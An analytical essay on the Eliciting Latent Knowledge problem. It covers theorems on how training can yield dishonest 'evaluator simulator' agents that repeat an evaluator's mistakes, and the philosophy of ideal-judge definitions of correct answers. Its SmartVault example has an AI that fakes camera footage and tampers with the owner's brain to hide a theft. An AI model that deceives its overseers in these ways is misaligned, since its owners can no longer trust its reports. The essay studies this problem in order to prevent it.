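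These small errors add up, because the probability of Y depends on all the variables upstream of it. For a fixed diagram, though, the total error is at most Cδ for some constant C. The true value of Y has a probability of 1 given the observation, so the agent must give it a probability of at least 1 − Cδ. If Cδ is less than 1/2, that probability is more than half, so the true value is the agent's best guess. If C were 20, for example, any regret δ below 0.025 would be small enough.

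C also depends on what the agent observes. The probability of Y given o is their joint probability divided by the probability of o, so a small error changes the result more when o is rare. The voltage pattern left by the transistor attack is rare because the attack is rare. An agent may need to be much more capable to draw the right conclusion from that pattern than to recognize an empty pedestal.

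The "suitable environments" must meet two further conditions. First, no single policy can be optimal in all circumstances, because an agent could follow such a policy and do well without learning how its environment works. Second, the agent's answer must affect its score only directly, not by changing something else that the score depends on. A reporter's training might violate the second condition if it also rewarded the reporter for the diamond's safety, because the owner would act on the reporter's answers and might prevent the theft.

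### Agents that learn the evaluator's mistakes

The problem arises when developers have to score answers they cannot check. Friedl and colleagues call an agent an evaluation simulator if it answers with whatever the evaluator believes. ARC's human simulator is an example, though the evaluator could also be a machine or a committee. If the evaluator were the ideal judge, the evaluation simulator would be the ideal-judge simulator.

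Theorem 5.1 deals with an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the agent's observations make one verdict most likely and a different answer most likely to be true:

the y with the highest P_world(E = y | o) ≠ the y with the highest P_world(Y = y | o).

According to the theorem, every robustly capable agent is then dishonest and simulates the evaluator.

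Suppose the engineer approves 90% of programs whose only fault is that they mishandle leap years. An agent that spots the fault can expect a score of 0.9 for calling the program correct and 0.1 for calling it incorrect, so the optimal policy is to call it correct. If she approved only 30% of these programs, the honest answer would have an expected score of 0.7, and the optimal policy would be to give it. Her errors would still follow a pattern, but they would not count as learnable in this sense, because they would not change her most likely verdict. Occasional random slips would not count as learnable either.

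The proof generalizes the same calculation. The most likely verdict scores highest, so a robustly capable agent gives that verdict even where it differs from the most likely truth. The proof must also show that the agent does not believe its own answer. For this step, Friedl and colleagues cite a version of Theorem 4.1, which requires observations that settle the question. The definition of a learnable mistake does not require such observations, but the result of Richens and Everitt is enough without the theorem. An agent that is optimal under every change has an accurate model, so no one could make a better guess about the program from the same observations.

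However, this agent cannot always match the evaluator. It gives her most likely verdict, and on the programs with leap-year faults her actual verdict differs 10% of the time. It simulates her only in the weaker sense that it guesses her verdict as well as its observations allow, which is the same sense that applied to the judge who knows all the facts.

### A perfect record in training

Better labels would prevent such mistakes, so Theorem 5.2 is more important. It considers an evaluator who is always right in training but wrong under at least one condition outside it. Even with this evaluator, training may produce the evaluation simulator if the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training.

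The proof compares two goals that an agent might acquire. One rewards it for giving the most likely truth, and the other for matching the evaluator:

U_truth = 1 if D is the most probable value of Y given o, and 0 otherwise

U_match = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise.

As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same policies are optimal for both goals, so the training environment does not distinguish between them. An agent that has an accurate model and always pursues U_match therefore performs perfectly in training. When the evaluator is wrong, it knowingly repeats her errors and does very badly by U_truth. In the code example, it would label every simple program correctly but approve the faulty programs that the engineer fails to catch.

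Friedl and colleagues prove this as a special case of a lemma about goals. If two goals reward the same behavior in training but sharply different behavior elsewhere, a strategy that could output any agent robustly capable in training could output one with the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent remains competent under the new conditions but pursues something its developers did not intend.

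The proof relies heavily on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either one. Once the proof has shown that the simulator does as well in training as an honest agent, indifference immediately implies that the strategy may output the simulator. The theorem shows that agents' behavior in training is not enough to guarantee honesty.

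### If the evaluator is never wrong

Theorem 5.2 also requires an evaluator who makes at least one mistake, and the ideal judge is supposed to make none. Friedl and colleagues remark only that an evaluator who is never wrong cannot make learnable mistakes, but their definitions imply more than that.

Suppose that E = Y under every change in conditions. Then, for every observation o and value y,

P_world(E = y | o) = P_world(Y = y | o).

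The most likely verdict is always the most likely truth. U_truth and U_match now have the same optimal policies everywhere, so there is no condition in which pursuing one would show up as a failure by the standard of the other. A robustly capable agent has an accurate model, so its best guess about the verdict is also its best guess about Y, which is by definition the honest answer. An agent that only tries to match the judge is therefore honest.

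This result is close to line 5, but it does not need line 1, because it requires only that the judge's verdict always match the truth, not that it define the truth.

The same result holds for the football referee with the 99% accurate linesmen, if an infallible video review rewards him after the match for every correct call. His best policy is to follow the linesmen, so his calls are all honest, though he will sometimes lose the reward. He can't see the video before he decides, just as a reporter can't see the verdict of a judge who knows all the facts.

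If the agent could see an infallible verdict before answering, it would know the truth, and its answer would be both truthful and honest. ARC's setup complicates this because it has a separate predictor and reporter, whereas the diagram has a single agent. A reporter that could see the verdict might say the diamond is safe while the predictor believed it was gone. That answer would match the information available to the whole system, but it would not tell the owner what the predictor believed.

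The judge's infallibility makes it safe to simulate her, but it does not ensure that training produces a simulator of her. Suppose she labels all the training examples herself. An ordinary engineer may agree with her on every one of them and still go wrong on harder code. An agent that aims instead to match the engineer would then have a perfect training record, and the lemma about goals applies to it as before.

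An evaluator inside the diagram also probably cannot be infallible. Friedl and colleagues represent the evaluator as a variable, E, in the environment, and they allow changes to any of the environment's variables, including E. For example, somebody might bribe the engineer or alter the verdicts on their way to the training computer. An agent that tried to match E would then give the altered verdict, while an honest agent would not. Taken literally, their framework therefore always contains a condition under which the evaluator is wrong, however good she normally is.

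The ideal judge avoids this problem because she is hypothetical, so nobody in the vault can bribe her. But because she is hypothetical, she also cannot label training data. The labels have to come from real people or machines, which can make mistakes and which a capable AI might be able to influence. Theorem 5.2 applies to them even if the ideal-judge definition is true.

### Without a shared variable

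All these results depend on Y appearing in both the agent's diagram and the true one. Friedl and colleagues assume that the two diagrams contain the same variables, that each variable has a unique name, and that questions refer to variables by name. The agent can be wrong about how the variables are related, like the referee who thinks somebody has bribed his linesmen, but its diagram must include all of them.

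The assumption sets aside ontology mismatch, the problem that made the ideal-judge definition attractive. If the predictor has no variable for the diamond's location, P_agent(Y = y | o) is undefined, and the definition of honesty can't be applied to any answer. If the true diagram also lacks the variable, the definition of truthfulness fails too. An infallible evaluator is then also undefined, since infallibility means that E always equals Y.

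One could fill the gap by defining the missing variable Y as the judge's E. She would then be infallible by definition, and every reporter that matched her would be truthful. But the same approach would also make the engineer who approves programs with leap-year faults infallible. If "correct code" meant code that she approves, she would never make a mistake and Theorem 5.2 would never apply to her, even though the programs would still fail on February 29.

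Another option is to keep the agent's beliefs but use a translation c to put them into human terms. An honest answer would then be the one that the translated beliefs make most probable. This lets the definition apply even when the agent has no variable for diamonds, but it raises the question of which translation to use.

In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano compares two ways of translating an AI's descriptions into human terms. The AI distinguishes a situation where there is a cat in the room from one where somebody has hacked the camera to show a video of a cat. The intended translation, c, maps the first description to a real cat and the second to a hack. The indirect translation, c*, is based on what the video would show and what a person would infer from it, so it maps both descriptions to a real cat. If the AI is certain that the camera has been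 hacked and someone asks whether it is showing what is in the room, the honest answer is "no" under c and "yes" under c*.

Christiano suggests that the two translations might differ in how smoothly they change across similar cases. In some cases close to the hacked camera, the hacker was a little careless and the fake is visible. Both translations describe those cases as hacks. When the hacker's work becomes flawless, c still describes a hack, but c* abruptly switches to describing a real cat. Christiano finds the idea appealing but hasn't been able to make it work. A training method would need a measure of which of the AI's descriptions are close to each other, and it is hard to learn one without relying on c* itself.

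The ideal-judge definition would let the judge choose the translation. If she saw only the video, she would give the same verdicts as c*.

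## When idealizing the judge changes the facts she is asked about

A judge who reasons perfectly, has the predictor's evidence and understands its concepts would detect the transistor attack. She could still be the wrong person to ask about parts of it, because a world that contains someone like her differs from the SmartVault owner's world. The ideal-judge definition belongs to a family of philosophical definitions that share this difficulty.

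A response-dependent definition explains a property by the responses that it produces in people. The usual form is

x is F ⇔ x would produce response R in subjects S under conditions C.

If F is "red", then R might be the experience of seeing something red, S people with normal eyesight, and C ordinary daylight. *Response-Dependence* (Yates 2008), a survey of the subject, credits the term to the philosopher Mark Johnston and describes how others have extended the idea from colors and tastes to moral values. The idea is appealing because tomatoes still count as really red, even though being red consists in a power to affect us.

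The ideal-judge definition also has this form. F is "a correct answer", R is the act of giving that answer, S is the judge, and C covers her improved reasoning, evidence and concepts.

### The conditional fallacy

The word "would" causes the trouble because, if conditions C don't hold, one has to imagine bringing them about, and this may change x. Shope (1978) named the resulting mistake in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* and traced it through the writings of six epistemologists, including Roderick Chisholm and Gilbert Harman.

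Southwood, in *Contractualism for Us As We Are*, illustrates the fallacy with an old analysis of ability, on which a person can scream if choosing to scream would result in her screaming. Someone attacked in a dark street may be too terrified even to consider screaming. If she did choose to scream, she would succeed, but only because she would no longer be paralyzed by fear. The analysis therefore wrongly implies that she can scream now.

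In *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, Brogaard and Salerno (2005) retell one of Shope's own cases, which concerns a theory of knowledge. On this theory, a justified belief counts as knowledge if it has no defeaters. A defeater is a truth that would remove the person's justification for that belief if she were justified in believing the truth. Suppose it is raining in Oslo, and Ann has never thought about the weather there. She knows that she doesn't believe it is raining in Oslo. But if she came to believe it with good reason, she would no longer be justified in thinking that she doesn't believe it. The fact that it is raining is therefore a defeater, so the theory implies that Ann doesn't know that she lacks this belief.

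Shope also found the fallacy in ethics, for example in John Rawls's definition of "good". Southwood cites him for the same charge against ideal-observer theories, which closely resemble the ideal-judge definition. These theories say that people ought to do whatever they would want to do if they were fully informed and rational. Suikkanen, in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, tests a similar account of goodness on a squash player who would hit his opponent if he tried to shake her hand after losing a match. A fully rational version of him would stay calm and want to shake hands. The account therefore implies that shaking hands is a good thing for the real player to do, even though he would hit her.

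The best-known example is the shy chameleon in *How to Speak of the Colors* (Johnston, 1992). It is green in the dark, but it can sense when somebody is about to look at it and blushes bright red just beforehand. If anyone looked at it in good light, it would look red. Defining its color by how it would look therefore makes it red in the dark, even though it is green.

*Truth as Sort of Epistemic* (Wright 2000) gives the general rule that a definition of this kind can hold as a matter of meaning only if bringing about C could never change whether x is F. A claim may be true in a situation x but false in x⁺, which is x with the judge added. If the judge is right about x⁺, she rejects the claim, and the definition wrongly makes it false in x. If she accepts the claim, the definition gives the right result for x, but only because she is wrong about x⁺.

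Alvin Plantinga used the point in 1982 against theories that equate truth with what people would believe in ideal conditions, a view often attributed to Hilary Putnam. Let Q state that ideal conditions obtain, and let B(p) state that people in those conditions believe p. The theory is that, necessarily,

p ⇔ (if Q were true, B(p) would be true).

As Brogaard and Salerno lay it out, the argument applies this to Q itself:

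1. Q is true if and only if B(Q) would be true if Q were.
2. Suppose Q is true. By line 1, B(Q) would be true if Q were, so B(Q) is true.
3. So Q implies B(Q), and does so necessarily, because line 1 is itself necessary.
4. So if Q were true, B(Q) would be true.
5. By line 1 again, Q is true.

Ideal conditions therefore already hold, which nobody believes. Plantinga derived that they hold necessarily, so an ideal knower must exist. He concluded that the only sensible way to accept such a theory is to believe in God. Wright observes that the same steps, with Q replaced by "there is a unique omniscient being", prove that such a being exists, so something must be wrong with the formula.

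A reporter that followed the ideal-judge definition would make the same mistake if the owner asked it whether an ideal judge exists. The judge would say yes, because she would exist in the hypothetical situation where she answers the question.

### What the judge would get wrong about the vault

Few owners would ask that, but suppose the owner learns that something is wrong with the camera and asks, "Does any human understand how this attack works?" The true answer is no, because the transistor attack relies on physical principles that nobody has discovered. But the ideal judge is a human who has learned those principles from the predictor, so she would truthfully say yes about her own situation. The ideal-judge simulator repeats her answer, and the owner may start looking for an expert who doesn't exist.

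The problem remains even though the judge is hypothetical and so doesn't count as a human in the owner's world. The definition depends on what she would say if she existed, and she would then count as a human.

Questions about what people will notice go wrong in the same way. If the fake footage is perfect, nobody will notice the theft. But the judge would notice it, so she would answer that somebody had noticed.

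Interference with the owner's brain causes an error in the other direction. Suppose the plan includes tiny machines that influence the owner's neurons so that she stops worrying about the diamond, and the ideal judge is an improved version of the owner herself. Idealizing her means removing the machines, because a perfect reasoner's thoughts wouldn't be steered by them. Wright quotes Putnam's list of good conditions for checking whether there is a chair in one's study, which likewise includes an unconfused mind and freedom from drugs and hypnosis. If the improved owner is asked whether anything has interfered with her brain, she will correctly say no, and the real owner will be falsely reassured. If the judge were a different person, they could report the interference with the owner's brain.

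The table compares the truth about the owner's world with what the improved owner would say about her own.

| Question | True answer in the owner's world | Improved owner's answer about her own world |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond still in the room? | No | No |
| Is the footage fake? | Yes | Yes |
| Does any human understand how this attack works? | No | Yes |
| Will anyone notice the theft? | No | Yes |
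| Has anything interfered with the owner's brain? | Yes | No |

The first two rows are safe because learning about transistors does not move a diamond or repair a camera. The same is true of most questions about the vault, such as which door the thief used or what weight the scale under the pedestal measured. Christiano and colleagues stress that the facts they most want to extract are "objective properties of the outside world", and such facts seldom depend on what anyone understands.

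Idealizing the judge could change even the diamond's location, unless she examines events that have already happened or forecast events that she does nothing to prevent. If someone with her knowledge had been guarding the vault all along, the thief might not have tried to steal the diamond, or the vault's AI might have needed a different plan to produce footage that satisfied her.

Philosophers have proposed several repairs for response-dependent definitions. *Response-dependence and Conditional Fallacy Problems* (2013) reviews them, adds another, and concludes that such definitions can be defended against the counterexamples. Philosophers designed the repairs mainly for properties like color, and some work better than others for a judge.

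### Reading the definition as a disposition

Johnston's repair starts from the difference between having a disposition and satisfying a simple "would" statement. Suppose an angel has resolved to make a glass cup shatterproof whenever something is about to hit it. The cup is fragile, but it wouldn't break if struck, because the angel would alter it first. Packing inside the cup can also mask its fragility by holding the glass in shape. Conversely, if an angel finds a gold chalice garish and plans to shatter it when it falls, the angel mimics fragility but doesn't make the chalice fragile.

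Johnston defines a disposition by the features that underlie it. A thing has the disposition to produce response R in subjects S under conditions C if it has intrinsic features that would cause R in S under C, leaving aside altering, masking and mimicking. The unobserved chameleon is green because its skin would look green if its shy temperament didn't interfere. Johnston concedes that this notion is "inevitably somewhat stipulative".

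For the ideal judge, the repaired definition would be that an answer is correct if the situation is disposed to elicit it from her. Removing the machines from the owner's brain then counts as altering, like the angel's work on the cup. If we set that removal aside, the machines are still there for her to report.

The question about human understanding is harder because the judge's own understanding, which is part of C, alters the situation. In the chameleon's case, one can remove the temperament and keep the viewer, but removing the understanding here leaves no ideal judge to respond. David Lewis's analysis of dispositions, which Suikkanen mentions as another repair, has the same problem. It requires the features that underlie the disposition to stay the same during the test, but the fact that no human understands the attack cannot remain true while a human who understands it gives her verdict.

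One could say that the judge should answer as if her arrival had changed nothing. The ideal-judge simulator would then have to predict what she would say about a situation without her in it. This gives the right answers, but Johnston's account of dispositions doesn't explain how she would judge a situation from outside it.

### Putting the conditions in a proviso

Wright's solution is to move the conditions to the front. His provisional equations have the form

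if C obtained, then (p would be true ⇔ the judge would believe p).

While somebody is looking at the chameleon, it is red and it looks red, so the equation holds. The equation implies nothing about the chameleon's color in the dark. Wright makes the same change to the case of the omniscient being, who would believe all and only the truths that would obtain if it existed. This is obviously right, and it doesn't imply that the being exists.

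The equations also handle a puzzle due to the logician Frederic Fitch. Take a claim such as "the attack works by heating the memory chip, and nobody will ever have good reason to believe that it does". There must be many such truths, since people never investigate most things. But no rational judge could believe this one, because having good reason to believe the first half would make the second half false. Under the original definition, the claim could therefore never be correct. Under Wright's version, it can be true as long as nobody examines it. If a judge did examine it, it would be false and she would not believe it, as the equation requires. An owner might well care about such truths, since she should fear attacks that nobody will ever detect the most.

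Wright acknowledges that the repaired equation, being provisional, no longer defines or analyzes truth. He doesn't need it to, because his aim is to show that truth has a conceptual link to what people would believe in good conditions, and that link can exist even if nobody ever reaches those conditions.

The problem is much worse for ELK. No human has learned the predictor's concepts, so the provisional definition's opening condition is false in every case that matters. The definition therefore gives no answers about the owner's vault, including where the diamond is. The original definition gave wrong answers to a few unusual questions, but this one doesn't answer the questions people wanted a definition for. The ideal-judge simulator would have to predict the judge's verdict about her own situation, x⁺, where that verdict would be correct. A reporter could tell the owner anything about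 x without violating the definition.

One might apply the judge's verdict about x⁺ to x whenever her arrival would not move the diamond, since the diamond is then in the same place in both situations. This restores the answer about the diamond and excludes questions whose answers her arrival would change. However, it assumes that the diamond already has a location in x, where no qualified judge has considered the matter. The definition was supposed to explain what makes an answer about that location correct, but this approach relies on a fact about the diamond that doesn't come from the judge.

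The proviso also doesn't cover changes caused by the judge's response rather than by her conditions. Imagine a chameleon that is green in good light but turns red the moment it looks green to someone. All the viewing conditions hold while it is still green, so the proviso doesn't exclude the case, but by the time the viewer has responded, the color has changed.

The judge can also change the facts by answering. Suppose she is asked "Has anyone reached a verdict about this attack?" She has all the evidence, concepts and time she needs, but nobody, including her, has reached a verdict yet. The true answer is no, but giving that answer makes it false. Adding a time to the question solves this example, because she can truthfully say that nobody had reached a verdict by noon. It doesn't help with "Will anyone ever reach a verdict?", because her answer falls within the period the question covers.

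### A different judge for each question

Johnston mentions a real substance, rhodopsin, that behaves rather like the shy chameleon. This light-sensitive chemical in the eye's rods is crimson in the dark. Bright light bleaches it yellow and then transparent, so good viewing conditions destroy the color. People know it is crimson because they can look at it in light too dim to bleach it.

This suggests choosing conditions to suit the question, a strategy that *Response-dependence and Conditional Fallacy Problems* develops. For example, dim light is best for judging the color of rhodopsin, while daylight is best for tomatoes. A judge asked whether any human understands the attack could review what every expert knows without learning how the attack works. She would know less than the judge who has the predictor's concepts, but she would give the right answer. Similarly, a judge asked whether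 anyone will notice a theft could study what people will see and think without ever looking into the vault.

Changing the judge also blocks Plantinga's argument in its original form. Brogaard and Salerno point out that the argument needs one set of conditions that is ideal for judging every statement, including the statement that those conditions hold. If each statement has its own conditions, line 1 of the argument no longer follows.

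But they find that the statement "conditions are ideal for determining whether some statement is true" defeats this strategy too. Any conditions that are ideal for judging this statement also make it true. With a little modal logic, the definition then implies that the statement is true in every possible world, so no world could exist without thinkers in it. The owner is unlikely to ask her reporter about this statement, but the counterexample means that changing the conditions from question to question cannot produce a definition that works for every statement.

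A more practical problem is that some questions need two kinds of judge at once. To answer "Is the vault under an attack that nobody will ever detect?", a judge must be able to detect the attack, but if she detects it, the answer becomes no. One could put the two halves of the question to different judges and let the reporter combine their verdicts, though then no single judge would give the correct answer.

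The ideal-judge simulator would have to predict a whole panel of judges and work out which of them to consult for each question, using a rule that somebody must supply. The rule can't be "whatever conditions lead to the right answer" because, as Wright points out, even the most extreme realist could accept a definition with conditions like that. A useful rule would have to identify the questions whose answers a given judge's presence would change, which requires comparing the world with her in it to the world without her.

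Another familiar adjustment, which Yates describes, helps less. It ties the definition to the actual responses of actual people, so that tomatoes would stay red even if surgery made them look green to everyone. This specifies whose responses count, but idealizing the judge changes the facts she responds to, and that problem would remain even if the definition specified her standards completely.

### A judge outside the situation

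In Michael Smith's adviser model, the improved person stays outside the situation and advises the real one. The question is what the squash player's calm self would want the real, bad-tempered player to do, not what the player would do if he were calm. The calm self knows that the real player can't control his temper, so he wants the player to walk off without shaking hands. Overton (1996), reviewing one of Smith's papers, contrasts asking one's rational self for advice with following its example.

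For ELK, the corresponding definition would be

a is a correct answer to q in x ⇔ the judge, from outside x, would give a as her answer about x.

The notation J(q, x) was ambiguous because "her answer about x" didn't specify whether x contained her. Once she is outside x, she gives the right answer in all five rows of the table. She understands the attack, but she reports that nobody in x does. She sees the theft and says that nobody in x will notice it. She has no machines in her brain and can say that the owner does. If asked whether an ideal judge exists in x, she says no, which also answers Plantinga's argument.

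Suikkanen notes that the adviser model can't repair the definition of red, since chameleons have no fully rational selves to advise them. The ideal judge avoids this problem because she can believe that a chameleon is green without anyone having looked at it, whereas a thing can look green only to someone who is there to see it. Southwood's theory of morality has a different problem with the adviser model. His theory bases right and wrong on the rules that perfectly rational people would agree to live by, but people cannot agree on how somebody else is to live. The ideal judge avoids this problem too, because people can have beliefs about how somebody else lives.

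The judge does have to reword some of the questions. Wright's example is the remark "Somebody is standing behind you". If you turn round to check, the person is no longer behind you. You have still verified the claim, though you would now word it differently. Similarly, when the owner asks whether anything has interfered with "my brain", the judge must take this to mean the owner's brain, and she must take "any human" to mean any human in the owner's world. If the definition applied to the words instead of the claim, the original errors would come back.

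She also can't look around in a situation that doesn't contain her, so she needs a record of it. A record of the vault might be enough to answer the question about the diamond. But to say whether any human understands the attack, she must know what people everywhere understand, which neither the footage nor the vault's sensors would show. If she relies on the predictor's internal state, her answer can only be as good as the predictor's knowledge of human experts.

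Christiano and colleagues' SmartVault story already contains this kind of separation, because the owner who judges a predicted future is not yet living in it. Machines may have altered her brain in that future, but they have not altered it when she judges the forecast. ARC introduces this arrangement as a way to choose plans, not as a definition of a correct answer.

The separation in the story isn't complete, because the evaluator may live in the future she approves. Suppose she asks whether anyone will notice the theft if the plan goes ahead, and the reporter correctly says no. If the vault then carries out the plan, she will know about the theft, which makes the answer false. For the answer to stay true, the question has to be about what would happen if she approved the plan without hearing the answer. A purely hypothetical judge doesn't have this problem, because nobody in the vault's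 world hears from her.

Under the adviser definition, the ideal-judge simulator has to model both the judge and the people in the world she is asked about, who understand much less than she does. It must predict what she would conclude about that world using everything she understands. A reporter that simulated a judge inside the situation would only have to predict her report of what she herself knows.

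The usual training data would not show which of these judges a reporter had learned to simulate, because the judges agree in cases that people can follow. In those cases, somebody understands how the attack works, somebody notices the theft, and nothing has interfered with the owner's brain. The two judges would first disagree about an attack that nobody understands.

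## Whether the verdict makes the answer correct or detects that it is

Moving the judge outside the situation allows her verdicts to match the facts about the owner's world, but it doesn't explain why they match. She might say the diamond is gone because she has discovered that it is, or her verdict might be what makes "gone" the correct answer. The "if and only if" in the ideal-judge definition is true either way.

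The puzzle goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an action is pious if and only if the gods love it. Euthyphro thinks that the gods' love makes the action pious, while Socrates thinks that the gods love it because it is already pious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* describes Wright's modern version, which he calls the Euthyphro contrast. If people's best judgments about a quality always match the facts, those judgments may either determine which things have the quality or only track it.

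The ideal-judge definition has the same two readings. On the constitutive reading, the judge's verdict makes an answer correct. On the detecting reading, something else makes it correct, and the judge reliably identifies correct answers.

### Red things, square things and diamonds

Wright proposes four tests for whether best judgments determine the facts. He applies them to his provisional equations, such as "if viewing conditions are good, then a thing is red if and only if the viewer judges it to be red". The equation passes if:

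- anyone who has the concept can tell that the equation is true just by thinking about it;
- the conditions say something more substantial than "whatever it takes to get the answer right";
- the conditions don't assume any of the facts that the judgments are meant to determine;
- nothing else explains why the equation passes the other three tests.

In Wright's view, redness passes all four. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-realist views of objectivity* describes the best conditions for judging redness as roughly those outdoors in the shade at lunchtime on a lightly overcast summer day. Anyone who understands the word "red" knows that an attentive person with normal eyesight can tell what is red in that light. Pain fails only the last test. People who judge that they are in pain are always right because they feel their pain directly, not because their judgment creates it.

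Shape is a weaker case for the view that the verdict makes the answer correct. To judge whether something is square, a person has to look at it from several sides, and it must keep its shape while she walks around it. Making that a condition of the verdict would assume facts about the object's shape. Wright considers avoiding this by having several people look from different sides at once. But a square also has four equal sides and four right angles, so measuring it with a ruler and a protractor can show that a judgment made by eye was wrong. People know only from experience that careful looking usually agrees with careful measuring.

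The diamond's location resembles shape in this respect. Suppose the judge reads the predictor's internal state and translates it perfectly. Whether she is right still depends on how accurate the predictor is, so we can't know that she will be right just by thinking about what "diamond" means. An inspector who opened the vault and tested the stone could overrule her. If we stipulate instead that she knows all the facts, she must be right, but only because those facts include the diamond's location. Wright's tests therefore favor the view that, for this question, her verdict detects the correct answer rather than making it correct.

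Piazza (2011), in *An Epistemology for the Platonist?*, also points out that the match between verdicts and facts is necessary if verdicts constitute the facts, but contingent if judges only detect them, since judges might have been worse at detecting them than they are. We can easily imagine a predictor with a false belief about the diamond and a judge who faithfully translates it, which again suggests that this judge is a detector.

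### Truth as what investigators would agree on

Someone could reply that the tests assume too much, because all truth depends on what people would accept under good enough conditions. The pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce described truth as "the opinion which is fated to be agreed to by all who investigate". In *Truth and Reality*, Hookway quotes this phrase along with Hilary Putnam's comment that it gives the pragmatists' constitutive account of truth.

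Peirce's view is more plausible than the idea that saying something makes it so, because it allows that everyone who has looked into a question so far may be wrong. It does rule out mistakes that would survive any amount of further investigation. Investigators would presumably discover the transistor attack if they continued long enough, so on this view the owner can be wrong about her diamond today.

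Putnam gave the idea its best-known modern form in 1981. *Experience* quotes his definition of truth as "some sort of (idealized) rational acceptability", which he also described as an ideal coherence among our beliefs. He compared ideal conditions for knowing things to physicists' frictionless planes, which nobody can build but real surfaces can approach.

Many readers took Putnam to mean a finished science in which people could justify every truth at once. He regretted the misunderstanding and denied that any single set of conditions could be ideal for every question. Wright also denies that Putnam followed Peirce on this point. The difference matters if a thief steals the diamond and destroys every trace. Investigators who arrive afterwards may never agree that the theft happened, however long they work. But the ideal conditions for judging whether the diamond is on its pedestal might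 include standing next to it at the time, where an observer would have seen the theft.

The best argument for the constitutive reading is that it is hard to say what the alternative amounts to. Putnam's essay *Realism and Reason* describes the realist picture he opposed, on which the world is independent of how anyone represents it and we might all be brains in a vat. A theory could therefore be useful, elegant, simple and plausible, and meet every other standard that people apply to theories, yet still be false. A defender of the constitutive reading can ask what would make such a theory false. Nobody could find the mistake, and anyone who tried to describe it would have to use the concepts and standards of evidence that the theory already satisfies.

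This argument is especially attractive when the predictor's model has no variable for diamonds. A realist seems to need some fact about which arrangements of the model's variables amount to a diamond, and nobody has a formal account of that fact. The constitutive reading doesn't need one, because it defines the right answer about the diamond as the one people would be most justified in giving if they understood the model as well as possible.

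*Què és «veritat» en el realisme intern?*, a paper on Putnam's theory, objects that justification depends on context, however idealized it is, while truth does not. In the vault example, the judge is justified in saying that the diamond is in the room until she learns what the voltages mean. Each improvement puts her in a new context, and one can still ask whether the most improved judge is right. The paper concludes that Putnam's realist intuitions require only a deflationary view, which denies that truth is a substantial property shared by all true statements. On such a view, saying that it is true that the diamond is gone adds little to saying that the diamond is gone.

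Putnam himself gave up the definition. Only one of the four stages in his thinking about truth made truth depend on what people could know. He ended up combining a form of direct realism (perception puts people in touch with things themselves) with pluralism about truth (truth can amount to different things in different subjects). Hookway reports that most contemporary philosophers who draw on pragmatist ideas have rejected Peirce's account.

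### The diamond in the thief's bag

The realist replies that the diamond is gone whether or not any judge would say so. But the constitutive reading doesn't require a judge to exist. Piazza discusses a proposal by John Divers and Alexander Miller on which the truths of arithmetic depend on the judgments of ideal mathematicians. On their proposal, those truths could hold in a world without minds, as long as such mathematicians would accept them if there were any. A defender of the constitutive reading can likewise agree that the diamond would be gone even if nobody had ever thought about ideal judges. The defender and the realist disagree about whether it could be gone when the ideal judge would say it was still there.

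The realist can appeal to what explains the verdict. A thief carried the diamond away and left evidence that the judge understands, which is why she says it is gone. If the diamond were gone because she would say so, the explanation would be circular. Someone who thinks the verdict makes the answer correct might reply that "because" has two meanings, since the theft causes the verdict, while the truth of the answer consists in the verdict. That makes the view consistent. But the theft already explains the empty pedestal, the owner's loss and the verdict, so it is hard to see what the verdict adds.

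The constitutive reading may appeal partly because people do decide what the word "diamond" means. If they had always used it for good glass copies too, "there is a diamond in the room" would be correct even after a thief had swapped the stone for a copy, but the stone would still be in his bag. Christiano and colleagues' intuition that a translation should go by way of reality also fits the detecting reading better.

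### What is left for the simulator to get right

If the ideal judge's verdict makes an answer correct, a simulator of that judge only has to predict the verdict to answer correctly. Suppose the simulator says that the diamond is gone, and an inspector then finds a diamond on the pedestal. This could show that the simulator predicted the judge badly or that someone chose the wrong judge, but not that the judge's verdict was wrong. The simulator's answer might still not be honest, because it could be correct without reporting what the predictor believes.

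If verdicts only detect correct answers, the simulator is right because the judge is right, and we still need to explain why she is right. The philosopher Hartry Field made a similar demand of mathematical Platonists, who believe that numbers exist outside space and time and independently of our minds. He asked them to explain why the statements mathematicians accept about numbers are usually true. Platonists can't say that the numbers caused the mathematicians' beliefs, because things outside space and time have no effects. It seems they also can't say that the beliefs make the statements true, because the numbers would then depend on minds. Divers and Miller hoped to defend the Platonists by showing that arithmetic could depend on judgment while numbers remained independent of minds. Piazza argues that arithmetical truth does not depend on judgment in the way this defense requires.

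Correct judgments about diamonds are easier to explain than correct judgments about numbers because diamonds have effects. In the transistor attack, the planned actions will cause the theft, the predictor has learned what such actions lead to, and the judge reads the predictor's conclusion from its internal state. This explains how her verdict could detect the correct answer rather than make it correct.

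The idealized human first has to find the parts of the AI's internal state that concern the diamond. If her verdict makes an answer correct, whatever translation she settled on after ideal reflection would be the right one. If her verdict only detects correctness, she could settle on a wrong translation, so we need to explain why she would find the right one. ARC asks for this explanation when it asks for a description of how people would recognize the right translation. It refuses to rely on the hope that people would simply recognize it, which makes sense if they could get it wrong.

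### Chairs, ships and strawberries

Other questions depend more on the judge. ARC discusses several borderline cases to explain what it wants from a reporter.

One case is a version of the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after people replace all its parts one by one. An AI describes the world using constantly changing fundamental fields, and its owner asks whether the chair in front of her is the one she sat on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, Christiano and colleagues want the AI to say yes, even though it may not represent the chair as a single lasting object. If someone replaced every piece of the chair in that minute, it is unclear whether it is the same chair, but it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

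In another case, an AI has made a strawberry from scratch and put it on a plate. Christiano and colleagues don't require a reporter to say whether the object is really a strawberry, because it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as one. Whether miasma was present at the party is an even harder question, and ARC says that working out the desired answer would be a problem for philosophy, not machine learning.

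The constitutive reading is more believable in these cases. Two judges who know the ship's full history may disagree about whether it is still the same ship without either being mistaken. If the owner needs an answer, the judge she has chosen can give a ruling, and there may be nothing else for the answer to match. The same goes for whether the manufactured object counts as a "strawberry". But if two judges disagree about whether anyone replaced the planks, at least one of them is wrong. The same is true of whether the diamond is missing, since no reasonable definition of "diamond" or "room" puts a stone in a fleeing thief's bag inside the vault.

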